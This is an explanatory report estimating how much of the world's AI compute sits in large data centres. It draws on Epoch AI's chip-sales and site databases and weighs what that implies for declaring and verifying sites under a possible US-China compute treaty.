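# How much AI compute sits in large data centres, and what that means for monitoring a compute treaty

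## What a compute treaty would count, and why the location of chips matters

A compute treaty is an agreement between states to limit or monitor artificial intelligence through the hardware that runs it. It might cap the number of specialised chips each party may hold, or require notice before anyone trains a very large model. No such treaty exists, but researchers have drafted several, on the assumption that most of the world's AI chips are in a modest number of very large data centres, which states could declare and others could check. A monitor would then have a manageable list of buildings to watch, but if the assumption is wrong, it would have to search a great many ordinary server rooms or leave a good part of the hardware unmonitored.

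### Chips, sites and units

An AI chip is a data-centre processor for AI work, such as an Nvidia graphics processing unit (GPU) or a Google tensor processing unit (TPU). It multiplies large grids of numbers very fast. An AI model consists mostly of such numbers, called parameters. To train the model, the chips repeatedly run text through it, measure the error in its predictions, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce that error, covering trillions of words in total. Thousands of chips have to exchange results at every step, so developers have usually kept a training cluster in one building or a few neighbouring ones. Distributed training, which spreads one model across several sites, is possible but harder.

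Post-training turns the raw model into a useful one. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program grades the attempts, and the chips adjust the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Generating the attempts can take most of the chip time, and it works with slower connections between chips than the first stage of training needs. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. Each request uses between one and a few dozen chips, so a company can spread inference across many buildings. The same chips can do all of this work, and their operator can switch them between jobs within hours. Counting the chips at a site therefore shows its capacity but not which of these jobs it is running.

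A data centre is a building that supplies computers with power, cooling and network connections. A campus is a group of such buildings on one piece of land, often with a shared power supply and links fast enough for chips in different buildings to work as one cluster. The number of sites worldwide depends heavily on whether a register lists each campus as one site or lists its buildings separately.

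The basic unit of AI work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A common rule of thumb puts the cost of the first stage of training at

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D,$$

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Meta published both figures for Llama 3.1, a model it released in 2024: 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Generating one token at inference takes roughly 2 × *N*, a minute amount by comparison, though a popular model generates a great many tokens.

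Capacity needs a different unit, because chips differ in speed. An H100-equivalent (H100e) is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a chip that performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format common in training. A chip two and a half times as fast counts as 2.5 H100e. The conversion is rough, because inference speed often depends more on how quickly a chip can read its memory than on how quickly it does arithmetic. Two chips with the same H100e rating can therefore serve quite different numbers of users.

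The size of a training run is the cluster's capacity (the number of chips times the peak speed per chip), times the fraction of peak speed it achieves in practice, times the length of the run in seconds. With 16,000 H100s at 40 per cent of peak, the Llama run takes about 69 days.

Outsiders can observe signs of a site's electricity use and use them to estimate its compute. IT power is the electrical capacity available to a site's computers, excluding cooling and other overheads. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, or about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server, network and storage, so 100 megawatts of IT power can run about 70,000 of them. That cluster could repeat the Llama run in about 16 days. Nvidia's later Blackwell chips draw about 1.8 kilowatts and provide about 2.5 H100e each, so the same 100 megawatts can support about 140,000 H100e. An estimate based on a site's power can easily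 be wrong by a factor of two if the type of chip is unknown.

Total facility power is higher still, because cooling and conversion losses commonly add 10 to 40 per cent. Announcements of new campuses often give total power, and often the amount planned for a later year, so figures from different sources need converting to a common measure before they are added together. A "large site" here means a data centre or campus with roughly 100 megawatts of IT power or more.

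Governments already count compute in units of this kind. UA.News' *US prepares AI chip licensing for foreign data centers*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes a planned US export rule that would apply to data centres or networks that can provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies from China and other restricted countries. TechCrunch equates that with about 750 H100s. Such a cluster needs about one megawatt of IT power, a hundredth of what a large site needs. Negotiators have to choose the size threshold, the amount of compute above which an agreement requires a site to be declared or monitored. They could set it almost anywhere between those two sizes, or outside that range.

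### Why the proposals fix on hardware

Nobody can yet inspect an AI model and prove to a suspicious outsider what it will do, so an agreement that regulated the models themselves would be hard to verify. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists who advise the United Nations, judges current techniques inadequate for this and turns to computing power instead.

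The board argues for monitoring compute partly because training frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, takes so much of it. The amount has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, an increase of about a millionfold. Hardware on that scale fills buildings, so it is harder to hide than data or algorithms. Because it is physical, a government can also withhold it, whereas it can't take back an algorithm that has been copied. Hardware can also be counted, in chips, operations per second or memory.

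The board's last argument is that few companies have the resources to develop frontier AI, and that a single Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. This is a strong point about production, and it helps with chip accounting, which compares the chips produced with those declared, retired or destroyed. But it does not establish where chips go after they leave the factory. Even a chip from a closely watched plant can end up in a gigawatt campus or in a rented cage in a data centre in a third country. The board also warns that developers could rent capacity in other jurisdictions to escape checks that depend on location.

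An article in War on the Rocks compares AI hardware with two older problems in arms control, missile silos and fermenters. Silos are large, fixed and hard to mistake for anything else. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the plant around it is full of legitimate commercial secrets. A training cluster is large like a silo, with its power lines and cooling plant, but its purpose is ambiguous like a fermenter's, since the same chips may serve customers one week and a military programme the next. The article adds that as algorithms improve, a training run that stays within a compute limit may produce a model that the limit was meant to prevent, a problem that counting chips cannot solve.

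What a treaty counts therefore depends on what the parties want to restrain. They could limit the stock of chips, measured in H100e. Under the limit in the War on the Rocks article, each side must instead declare in advance any training run above a set number of FLOP. More recent proposals concern how companies divide their compute between uses. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log the GPU-hours of every workload and publish theGPU-hour split between research and serving customers. In its worked example, research on new capabilities falls from 66 per cent of a company's compute to 20 per cent.

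Even an allocation rule requires knowing where the world's data centres are. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) points out that the obvious way to cheat on almost any such limit is to do the forbidden work on compute that nobody monitors effectively. A perfect log of one building is of little use if the company or its government has another building with no log.

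### Declaring a site and verifying the declaration

A declared site is one whose location and chips a state has reported under an agreement. Such a report is easy to make but is weak evidence by itself. Verification requires evidence that the other parties would trust even if they thought the state had a motive to lie. For a data centre, they would want to know that it exists, that it holds the stated chips and no others, and, under many proposals, that the chips are used as the operator claims. They also need some assurance about undeclared sites, which inspecting declared sites cannot provide.

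The distinction has blocked agreements before. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspections mattered, but they also gave each side a chance to spy. Later that year, the two governments signed a treaty that did not cover underground tests. War on the Rocks concludes that each government had based its number on how much doubt it would accept, not on the technology.

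Data-centre inspections have the same drawback, since records that show compliance may also reveal how fast a country can mobilise its compute or how a laboratory organises its most valuable work. Engineers hope to reduce the problem with devices that report only the fact being checked, for instance by inferring the type of workload from power draw. The US think tank IFP considers none of these technologies mature and says that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people worldwide are working on them. It expects that, with today's tools, a reliable international agreement would require large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres.

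### Four claims inside the premise

"Most AI chips are in a few big data centres, so a treaty could be monitored" runs together several claims that need different evidence.

1. Most of the world's AI compute stands in large sites. This is a matter of counting, made harder by owners who seldom publish what they have.
2. States can declare those sites, and others can check the declarations, including what is inside the buildings.
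3. Monitoring equipment for the sites is cheap beside the cost of building them, whether it goes into new sites or into ones already running.
4. The compute outside the declared sites is too little to defeat the agreement.

The first claim can be true even if the fourth is false. Suppose declared sites held 90 per cent of all AI compute. For every million H100e in the world, 100,000 would be elsewhere, which is more than enough to fill a 100-megawatt site with H100s. The world's stock is many millions. The danger from the compute outside declared sites depends on its absolute size and on whether anyone can gather it. Chips scattered among thousands of unconnected owners pose a smaller threat than the same number under one government's control, even though the percentage outside declared sites is the same in both cases.

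The cost of monitoring also depends on how concentrated compute is. If too much of it turns out to be in small sites, the parties can lower the size threshold, but they must then equip and inspect many more buildings, probably at a higher cost per chip. Even if monitoring is cheap at the largest campuses, it may not be cheap at smaller sites.

### The politics in late 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated AI development here means AI systems doing the research that produces their successors. IFP's generally sympathetic assessment notes that the letter gives no specific justification for its claims and leaves "pacing" vague enough to cover many policies. IFP still recommends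 that the US government use its talks with China to prepare verification measures.

Those talks are the other event, and their history is discouraging. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes a 2024 meeting in Switzerland at which the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls. Later that year, though, the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to open a dialogue between their governments, as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reported. Officials held a first session in September during trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi visited Washington that month, both governments announced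 a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the next round was planned for November.

None of this amounts to negotiation over a compute treaty. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected a mechanism for notifying incidents but no comprehensive governance of AI. VOA also reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said at a council panel that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi agreed at their November meeting in Shenzhen that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no written statement from the talks that included this understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans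 in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has said how anyone would monitor compliance.

Even the dialogue's timetable is uncertain. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese outlet udn, gave 27 November as the agreed date for the next round. In December, Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, relaying the South China Morning Post, said the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear. It also reported that senior Chinese AI figures had rejected calls from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to slow frontier development, though they saw room for cooperation on safety.

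Trump opposes what he calls "globalist regulation" of AI. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects them to revive largely stalled AI legislation, with likely resistance from the White House.

Rivalry has also made the location of chips a political matter. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump has also threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres outside the United States, though TechRadar's *'We're going to keep it all in this country'* reports that he had not yet discussed it with his officials.

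## How many AI chips exist and who owns them

No public register of AI chips exists, and most chip companies don't publish how many they sell. The most thorough public count is *AI Chip Sales*, a database by the research organisation Epoch AI, which infers sales from company accounts, reported prices and analysts' estimates. Its total was about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025. Calculating the share of the world's compute in large sites requires dividing by a total like this, so errors in the total also affect the share.

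### From company accounts to H100-equivalents

For most chip designers the calculation has the form

$$\text{total H100e} = \sum_i \frac{R_i}{P_i} \times \frac{s_i}{s_{\text{H100}}},$$

where *R* is the revenue from one type of chip, *P* its average price and *s* its peak speed. The first fraction gives the number of chips, and the second converts it into H100e.

Nvidia supplies over 60 per cent of the total, according to Epoch AI, and reports its revenue from data-centre computing hardware every quarter. This revenue was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. Epoch AI's *Methodology* subtracts a few per cent for software and cloud services, then divides the rest among chip types, based mostly on what Nvidia's executives tell investors. For the last quarter of that year, for example, Nvidia reported $11 billion of revenue from its new Blackwell chips. At Epoch's price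 range of $33,000 to $42,000 per chip, that is 260,000 to 330,000 chips, or roughly 650,000 to 830,000 H100e at 2.5 H100e per chip.

The prices are the weakest input. Large buyers negotiate their own prices, and some of Nvidia's revenue comes from complete servers, which cost more than the chips inside them. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had sold 4 million Hopper-generation chips (the H100 and its successor, the H200) outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI had attributed about $126 billion to the same chips, which at $25,000 each would have meant 5 million. It settled on higher prices, partly to fit Huang's count, and its model now gives 4.3 million, so the close match for Hopper is not an independent test of the method.

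Blackwell is a better test. The model's estimate is 2.54 million chips through October 2025, compared with Huang's 3 million. In H100e, the two generations together come to about 10.7 million in the model and 11.5 million by Huang's figures, a 7 per cent gap that is small for an estimate of this kind.

Estimating the number of Google's chips takes more guesswork, because Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, which reports its revenue from AI chips but doesn't break it down by customer. About 65 per cent of Broadcom's $20 billion of AI semiconductor revenue in 2025 came from custom processors, and Epoch AI attributes about $12 billion of that to Google. It then estimates the price of a TPU from the cost of silicon, memory and packaging. The newest TPU costs about $5,000 to make, and at a gross margin of around 60 per cent Broadcom would charge about $12,000 for it.

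The answer also depends on which generation of TPU the factories were making in each quarter. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI revised its assumptions about that timing and about Broadcom's margins in January 2026. The estimated number of TPUs rose by 5 per cent, but their estimated computing power rose by 36 per cent.

The evidence for the other designers varies. AMD reports combined revenue for its AI chips and ordinary server processors, so Epoch AI has to estimate the split. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, publishes the number of chips it sells, which works out at about 110,000 of its main AI chip in 2025. For Huawei, Epoch relies on analysts, who disagree. The research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 800,000 Ascend chips for 2025, the brokerage Bernstein 700,000, and the US Commerce Department 200,000, perhaps because it counted only chips made entirely in China. Epoch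 uses a figure close to SemiAnalysis's, which it converts to 530,000 H100e.

Epoch AI converts chips to H100 equivalents (H100e) by comparing peak speeds in 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise than the 16-bit format standard in older comparisons. The choice seldom matters, since most chips run about twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit. It does matter for Cambricon's chip, which Epoch rates at 0.26 H100e but which would rate about 0.35 based on its reported 16-bit speed.

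Inference is a more serious problem for the H100e unit. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a November 2026 index of inference performance that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks using software tools) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. A treaty limit written in H100e would increasingly understate how much work the permitted chips could do for users.

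### Why the total moved from 15 million to 20 million

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's AI computing capacity at more than 15 million H100 equivalents (H100e) when the database opened. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates that figure to 8 January 2026. Four months later, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gave about 20 million.

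Most of the difference probably comes from a single quarter of sales. In January, Nvidia's latest accounts ran only to October 2025. The May article puts cumulative sales at about 16 million H100e by the end of September and 20 million by the end of December.

Epoch also changed its methods in between, but the changes largely cancelled out. The TPU revision can't have added more than about 1.3 million H100e, since Google held only about 5 million in total, including Nvidia chips, at the end of 2025. Cambricon added less than 40,000.

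The estimate for Amazon's chips, by contrast, was revised down. In the January version of *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, You, Somala and Edelman (2025) used satellite images and company statements to estimate that Amazon had 1.3 million of its Trainium2 chips at two campuses it had built for the AI developer Anthropic. They guessed that this was about half of all Trainium2 chips and arrived at 2.5 million. In February Amazon disclosed that it had 1.4 million. Epoch AI adopted the lower figure in March, which took about 0.7 million H100e off the total. The original estimate had been almost 80 per cent too high, even though the campuses were among the best-documented in the world.

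Epoch AI gives 90 per cent intervals for many of the individual estimates behind the 20 million total, such as those for one chip type in one quarter. It calculates them by repeatedly drawing each uncertain input at random from its range and recording the spread of results. Most of the intervals run from about two thirds of the central figure to one and a half times it. The same proportions would give a range of 13 to 30 million H100e for the total. This range is almost certainly too wide, because errors for different designers partly offset each other and Nvidia's own statements tightly constrain the largest component.

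The total is also a year old. Epoch AI finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. If sales in 2026 are 2.5 times those of 2025, the cumulative total will be between 45 and 55 million H100e at the end of the year. TPU shipments also suggest rapid growth. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 40 per cent of all the compute Google owned nine months earlier. If the world's compute grew 2.5-fold in a year, a tenth of it would grow from 2 million H100e to about 5 million, so a share that seemed tolerable during negotiations could be dangerous by the time a treaty took effect.

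### What the count misses

The total includes all delivered chips, many of which are not yet running. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100e were in use at the end of 2025 if chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation, and about 12 million if they take two. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and later that year that it took weeks. But Nvidia often books a sale when it delivers chips to a server assembler, well before they reach a data centre. Between a fifth and two fifths of all the AI compute ever sold may therefore have been in factories, warehouses or unfinished halls at the end of 2025, and a treaty that counted only working data centres would have missed it.

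Epoch AI's total is also larger than the compute in use because it includes chips that have failed or been retired. The error is small for now because most of the chips are new. By Epoch's estimates, the stock tripled in 2025, and the year's additions were 2.7 times those of 2024. Chips sold before 2024 therefore make up only about a tenth of the total, and without them it would still be about 18 million H100e. Retirements will matter more once sales growth slows.

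Epoch AI's count excludes the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, Intel's Gaudi line, and chips from start-ups such as Cerebras and Groq. It also leaves out Amazon's newest chip for lack of evidence. Epoch believes the designers it omits account for less than 10 per cent of the world's AI compute, though it calls its research on most of them "relatively limited and shallow". These designers' chips could therefore total up to about 2 million H100e. Meta alone has deployed hundreds of thousands of its own chips, although most are probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's power.

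The count also excludes consumer graphics cards. Nvidia's gaming, professional and automotive chips together bring in about a tenth of its revenue, and they are less suitable for large AI workloads. Some do small-scale AI work, but leaving them out makes little difference to an estimate of the compute available for frontier training.

Chinese production has little effect on the world total but a large effect on estimates of China's compute. If the Commerce Department was right and Huawei made only 200,000 chips in 2025, the world total would fall by about 2 per cent, but the estimate of China's stock, roughly 2 million H100e, would fall by nearly a fifth. A party to a treaty would care mostly about the estimate for China. Chips smuggled into China also complicate that estimate. Epoch AI's *Changelog* shows that Epoch added them to its ownership data in April 2026, which changes China's share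 but not the world total, since Nvidia had already booked the sales.

### Owners, users and countries

Most AI chips belong to a handful of "hyperscalers", the companies that run the largest cloud and internet data centres. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 63 per cent in the first quarter of 2024. Google had the most, about a quarter of the world total, and Epoch AI attributes Google's lead to the company's own TPUs. Meta had roughly a tenth.

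The five companies' share may be higher than 71 per cent. Epoch AI published that figure on 14 April 2026 and says it corrected an error the next day. The error had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, once under Oracle and once under "Other", which inflated the world total by about 1 million H100e. If the 71 per cent figure included this error, the correct share is closer to 75 per cent.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts the cloud company that provides rented chips as their owner. It also assigns some jointly owned data centres to the technology company involved, even where outside investors hold a stake. OpenAI and Anthropic barely appear as owners because they rent nearly all the chips they use.

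Epoch AI estimates who uses the chips separately from who owns them, and describes the results as more tentative than its standard data. OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025, which converts to about 1.7 million H100e, or 10 to 15 per cent of the compute then running. Anthropic probably had over a million H100e, and Elon Musk's xAI between 600,000 and 700,000. The frontier laboratories inside Google and Meta are harder to assess because their parent companies also use AI chips to choose advertisements and posts, and Google rents many of its chips to outside customers. If each laboratory used about half of its parent's compute, the two together used around 15 per cent of the world's compute, and all five developers together used less than half.

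The rest went to smaller developers, companies running openly available models, and other uses such as recommendation systems, image generation and biology. A treaty aimed at frontier AI still could not ignore it, because much of this hardware is the same kind that frontier laboratories use and can switch users quickly. In spring 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, about 300,000 H100e. The chips' location and owner stayed the same, but they now served a different frontier developer.

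The share of compute that OpenAI and Anthropic have left to expand into is also shrinking. Together they used perhaps 15 to 20 per cent of running compute at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, if their compute quadrupled every year while the world's tripled, their share would double in two and a half years.

The newest estimate by country uses customs records and data on domestic production. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in October 2026 that 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Earlier figures came from lists of known computing clusters. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found 75 per cent of the performance in its dataset in the United States and 15 per cent in China. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch's cluster data, cautions that Chinese figures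 are lower bounds because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

The customs figures agree with the cluster lists on the American share, which is reassuring because the customs figures don't depend on anyone having found the data centre. The difference between their estimates of China's share, 10 and 15 per cent, is harder to interpret because the two methods cover different hardware and periods. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) also puts the American share at about 75 per cent, and the European Union's at less than 5 per cent. It cites Epoch's cluster data for the American lead, so its figure adds little independent support.

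An agreement between just the United States and China would cover about 82 per cent of the world's AI compute, counted by location. If the world has 20 million H100e, the remaining 18 per cent is about 3.6 million. American companies with data centres abroad own some of that, and Chinese companies can rent capacity outside China. A treaty would therefore have to specify whether a chip falls under the country where it is located, the country of its owner or the country of its user.

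### Few owners, but an unknown number of sites

Five companies own most of the chips, but the ownership data don't show how many sites the chips occupy. Epoch AI's ownership estimates don't cover location, and Epoch notes that American hyperscalers commonly build abroad. If Google's chips were as efficient as Nvidia's Blackwells, its 5 million H100e would fill about 36 sites with 100 megawatts of IT power each. They could also be spread across 500 sites with 10,000 H100e each. The second arrangement would give a monitor nearly 14 times as many sites to visit, though Google's share of world compute would still be a quarter.

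The chips in the January count would draw over 10 gigawatts by themselves, and about twice that with servers, cooling and other overheads included. As a rough estimate, housing all of them would take more than 200 sites if each site drew 100 megawatts in total. Data on individual sites are needed to determine whether companies have built sites of that size.

Concentrated ownership makes declarations easier to collect. Five companies could report the location of more than two thirds of the world's AI compute, and each already needs to know where its chips are to power them, repair them and rent them out. Their governments could also compare the reports with the chip designers' sales records. A rule that applied only to frontier developers would work less well, because OpenAI and Anthropic would be reporting on data centres that mostly belong to other companies. The owners would have to declare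 the sites, and the developers could then report what they ran there.

The other 29 per cent, nearly 6 million H100e at the end of 2025, is harder to attribute to particular owners. It includes smaller cloud companies, xAI, Chinese companies and a large group that Epoch AI labels "Other". Epoch puts all Chinese buyers into one category, so its data can't show whether a few companies own most of China's compute. Cambricon's accounts give only limited evidence on this. Epoch reports that a single customer, widely thought to be TikTok's owner, ByteDance, accounted for 79 per cent of Cambricon's revenue in 2024, but that four new large buyers joined it in 2025. American negotiators could draw up a fairly complete list of the main owners on their own side from public sources, but for China they would depend on what the Chinese government disclosed or on intelligence.

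## How much of the stock stands in large sites

Sales records don't show where the chips went, so finding out requires looking for the buildings. Epoch AI has done this since November 2025 in a public database of AI data centres, which is the best available evidence on whether most AI compute is in large sites. The database treats AI buildings as one data centre if they have the same operator or hardware owner and are near each other, usually within 10 kilometres. The buildings don't have to be networked together, and a campus of eight buildings is listed once.

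### From satellite images to a number of chips

Epoch's analysts usually find a data centre by starting from a news report, a company announcement, a social media post or somebody else's database. A New York Times article on Amazon data centres in Mississippi, for example, led them to Madison County, where satellite images showed a large patch of freshly cleared land. The buildings on it matched an Amazon data centre they already knew in Indiana. The analysts also came across Amazon and Microsoft sites that were not yet on their list while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus campus in a business park in New Albany, Ohio.

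In overhead images, a data centre looks much like a warehouse or a factory, so Epoch AI looks for a combination of cooling units with large fans, a row of backup diesel generators, and an electrical substation. Data centres normally need an air-quality permit because their generators pollute, and the application often contains details missing from the images, such as the address, the owner and the number of planned buildings. It also gives the capacity of the generators, but this is becoming a poorer guide to a site's power because the largest AI sites increasingly install much less backup than they would need at full load.

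The cooling equipment is more useful, because almost all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat. Epoch took the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model that predicts a unit's capacity from the number and diameter of its fans and the floor space it takes up. The site's IT power follows from

$$\text{IT power} = \frac{\text{number of cooling units} \times \text{capacity of each}}{\text{cooling overhead}},$$

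where the overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. To get total facility power, Epoch multiplies IT power by 1.2 for hyperscalers and by 1.4 for other operators, unless it has better evidence about the site. One of Google's buildings in Omaha has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, for which the model gives 210.5 megawatts of cooling. A permit for the building states a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

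The next step goes from power to chips:

$$\text{number of chips} = \frac{\text{IT power}}{\text{power per chip} \times \text{server overhead} \times \text{IT overhead}}.$$

The two overheads cover the rest of the server and the site's network and storage. Together they come to a factor of about 1.74 for a recent Nvidia system. Epoch then converts the chips to H100 equivalents (H100e), as it does for its sales figures. If a company has disclosed its chips, Epoch can calculate power from the chips instead, which it trusts more. Companies usually haven't, so Epoch assumes that the owner installed the chips it was buying one quarter earlier.

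The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI uses chips that Oracle owns, is among the best-documented sites. Epoch AI found six sources for its power, which gave totals between 139 and 190 megawatts per building, and settled on 147. Dividing by 1.4 gives 105 megawatts of IT power per building, close to the 103 in the database. The third and fourth buildings, which opened in May 2026, had slightly larger chillers than the first two but otherwise the same design. Epoch inferred that they held the same number of servers, each drawing a little more power. That fitted the B300, a Blackwell chip whose sales were rising at the time, and Epoch entered 100,800 of them for the pair. At about 2.5 H100e per chip, each building holds about 127,000 H100e. By November the campus had 824 megawatts and 1.02 million H100e, which corresponds to eight such buildings.

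About 80 per cent of the IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). A site estimated at 100 megawatts therefore has an 80 per cent chance of having a real capacity between about 71 and 140 megawatts, and the database alone is not enough to tell whether such a site is just above or just below the line. Where Epoch had another value for comparison, its cooling model's estimates were between 77 and 118 per cent of that value. This range makes the model look more accurate than it is, because Epoch had tuned it on the same reference data. Larger mistakes happen when analysts misidentify the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, Epoch first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

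Estimating chips from power can produce worse errors. A June 2026 table from Epoch AI lists Alibaba's data centre at Zhangbei, north-west of Beijing, at 130,000 H100e as of January. A copy of Epoch's data that Globaia (2026) published in September lists it at 32,000 for the same date. The later figure is based on the assumption that the site's 169 megawatts supply about 213,000 H20s, a chip that Nvidia slowed for the Chinese market to comply with export rules. A change in the assumed chips would be enough to explain the fourfold drop, even if the estimate of the building stayed the same.

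### What the coverage figures measure

The database opened with 13 sites, all in the United States. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) put them at 2.5 million H100e, or about 15 per cent of the roughly 15 million delivered worldwide. At the end of March 2026, the listed sites held 5.2 million of 20.2 million H100e, or 26 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center*. The database had 75 sites by early August. In mid-September, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gave 86 sites and a share of 44 per cent. On 3 December, Epoch AI estimated the share at 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 per cent.

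Coverage tripled in 13 months, mostly because Epoch found more of the sites. The September copy of the data includes a month-by-month history of every site listed by then. Together, those sites already held about 9 million H100e at the end of March, or 45 per cent of the world total that Epoch was using. Epoch's figure at the time was 26 per cent because it had not yet found many of them. The 45 per cent is probably somewhat too high, since the history assumes that each site filled up steadily between observations, whereas a new building adds nothing until it starts running. Even so, the share held by this fixed set of sites hardly changed between March and September.

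Epoch measures coverage against chips in operation. The 20.2 million it used for March is about what chip designers had sold by the end of December, so it seems to allow one quarter for installation. The figure for December 2026 can be estimated roughly from the database, which on 30 November had 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. At the September copy's rate of about 1.05 million H100e per gigawatt, those sites would hold about 16.5 million. If that is 46 per cent of the chips in operation, about 36 million H100e were running worldwide. The listed sites would hold only about a third of all the chips sold by the end of the year, perhaps 45 to 55 million H100e.

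By the same arithmetic, the ends of Epoch's interval seem unlikely. If the 99 sites hold 16.5 million H100e, coverage of 79 per cent would mean only 21 million were running worldwide, barely more than chip designers had sold by a year earlier. Coverage of 30 per cent would mean 55 million, at the top of the range for all chips sold by the end of 2026, including those not yet installed. Either extreme would require large errors in both the site estimates and the world total.

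### Large sites within the list

The five largest sites by compute were also the five largest by power in the 30 November edition of the database.

| Site | Chip owner | Main users | IT power (MW) | Compute (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 |
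| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

Together they had 4.4 gigawatts of IT power, 28 per cent of the total in the database, and about 4.85 million H100e, about 13 per cent of all the AI compute then running in the world. The ranking changes quickly. Three days earlier, Epoch AI listed Colossus 2 at 1.11 million H100e and had Google's campus at Pryor, Oklahoma, in fifth place instead of Prometheus.

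These five are almost certainly the only listed sites above 500 megawatts. On 27 November the fifth-largest by power was DayOne Nusajaya, a campus in Malaysia with 473 megawatts. The database gained about 0.6 gigawatts over the next three days, at least 0.5 of it from updates to Colossus 2 and Prometheus.

Measuring the share above lower cut-offs requires figures for each site, which Epoch's June table gives in H100e. The table lists 39 sites with chips already running. Of these, 25 had at least 100,000 H100e each, which takes about 95 megawatts at the database's average ratio, and together they held 89 per cent of the listed compute. Sites with less than about 50 megawatts' worth of compute held only 3 per cent.

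Both shares have probably fallen since, because Epoch has added smaller sites. At least four of the sites it added between June and September have less than 50 megawatts. One is a 17-megawatt (IT power) group of about 12,400 chips that SpaceXAI runs in an Atlanta building it shares with other tenants. Epoch counts only SpaceXAI's part, although an inspector would have to deal with the whole building. Another is CoreWeave's 42-megawatt site in Norway. Epoch estimates that its newer chips amount to 51,000 H100e, compared with 32,000 at Zhangbei, which has four times the power.

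### Whether that makes "most"

The list covers 46 per cent of the world's running AI compute. If sites above 100 megawatts now hold 80 to 90 per cent of the listed compute, the large sites on the list would hold 37 to 41 per cent of the world total. There would be about 50 of these sites if their average size is similar to June's. Public evidence therefore supports only this share, which is less than the "most" in the premise.

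Large sites could hold more than half of the world's AI compute, because Epoch hasn't located 54% of it. They would need roughly another 10 percentage points, so about a fifth of the unlocated compute would have to be in sites above 100 megawatts.

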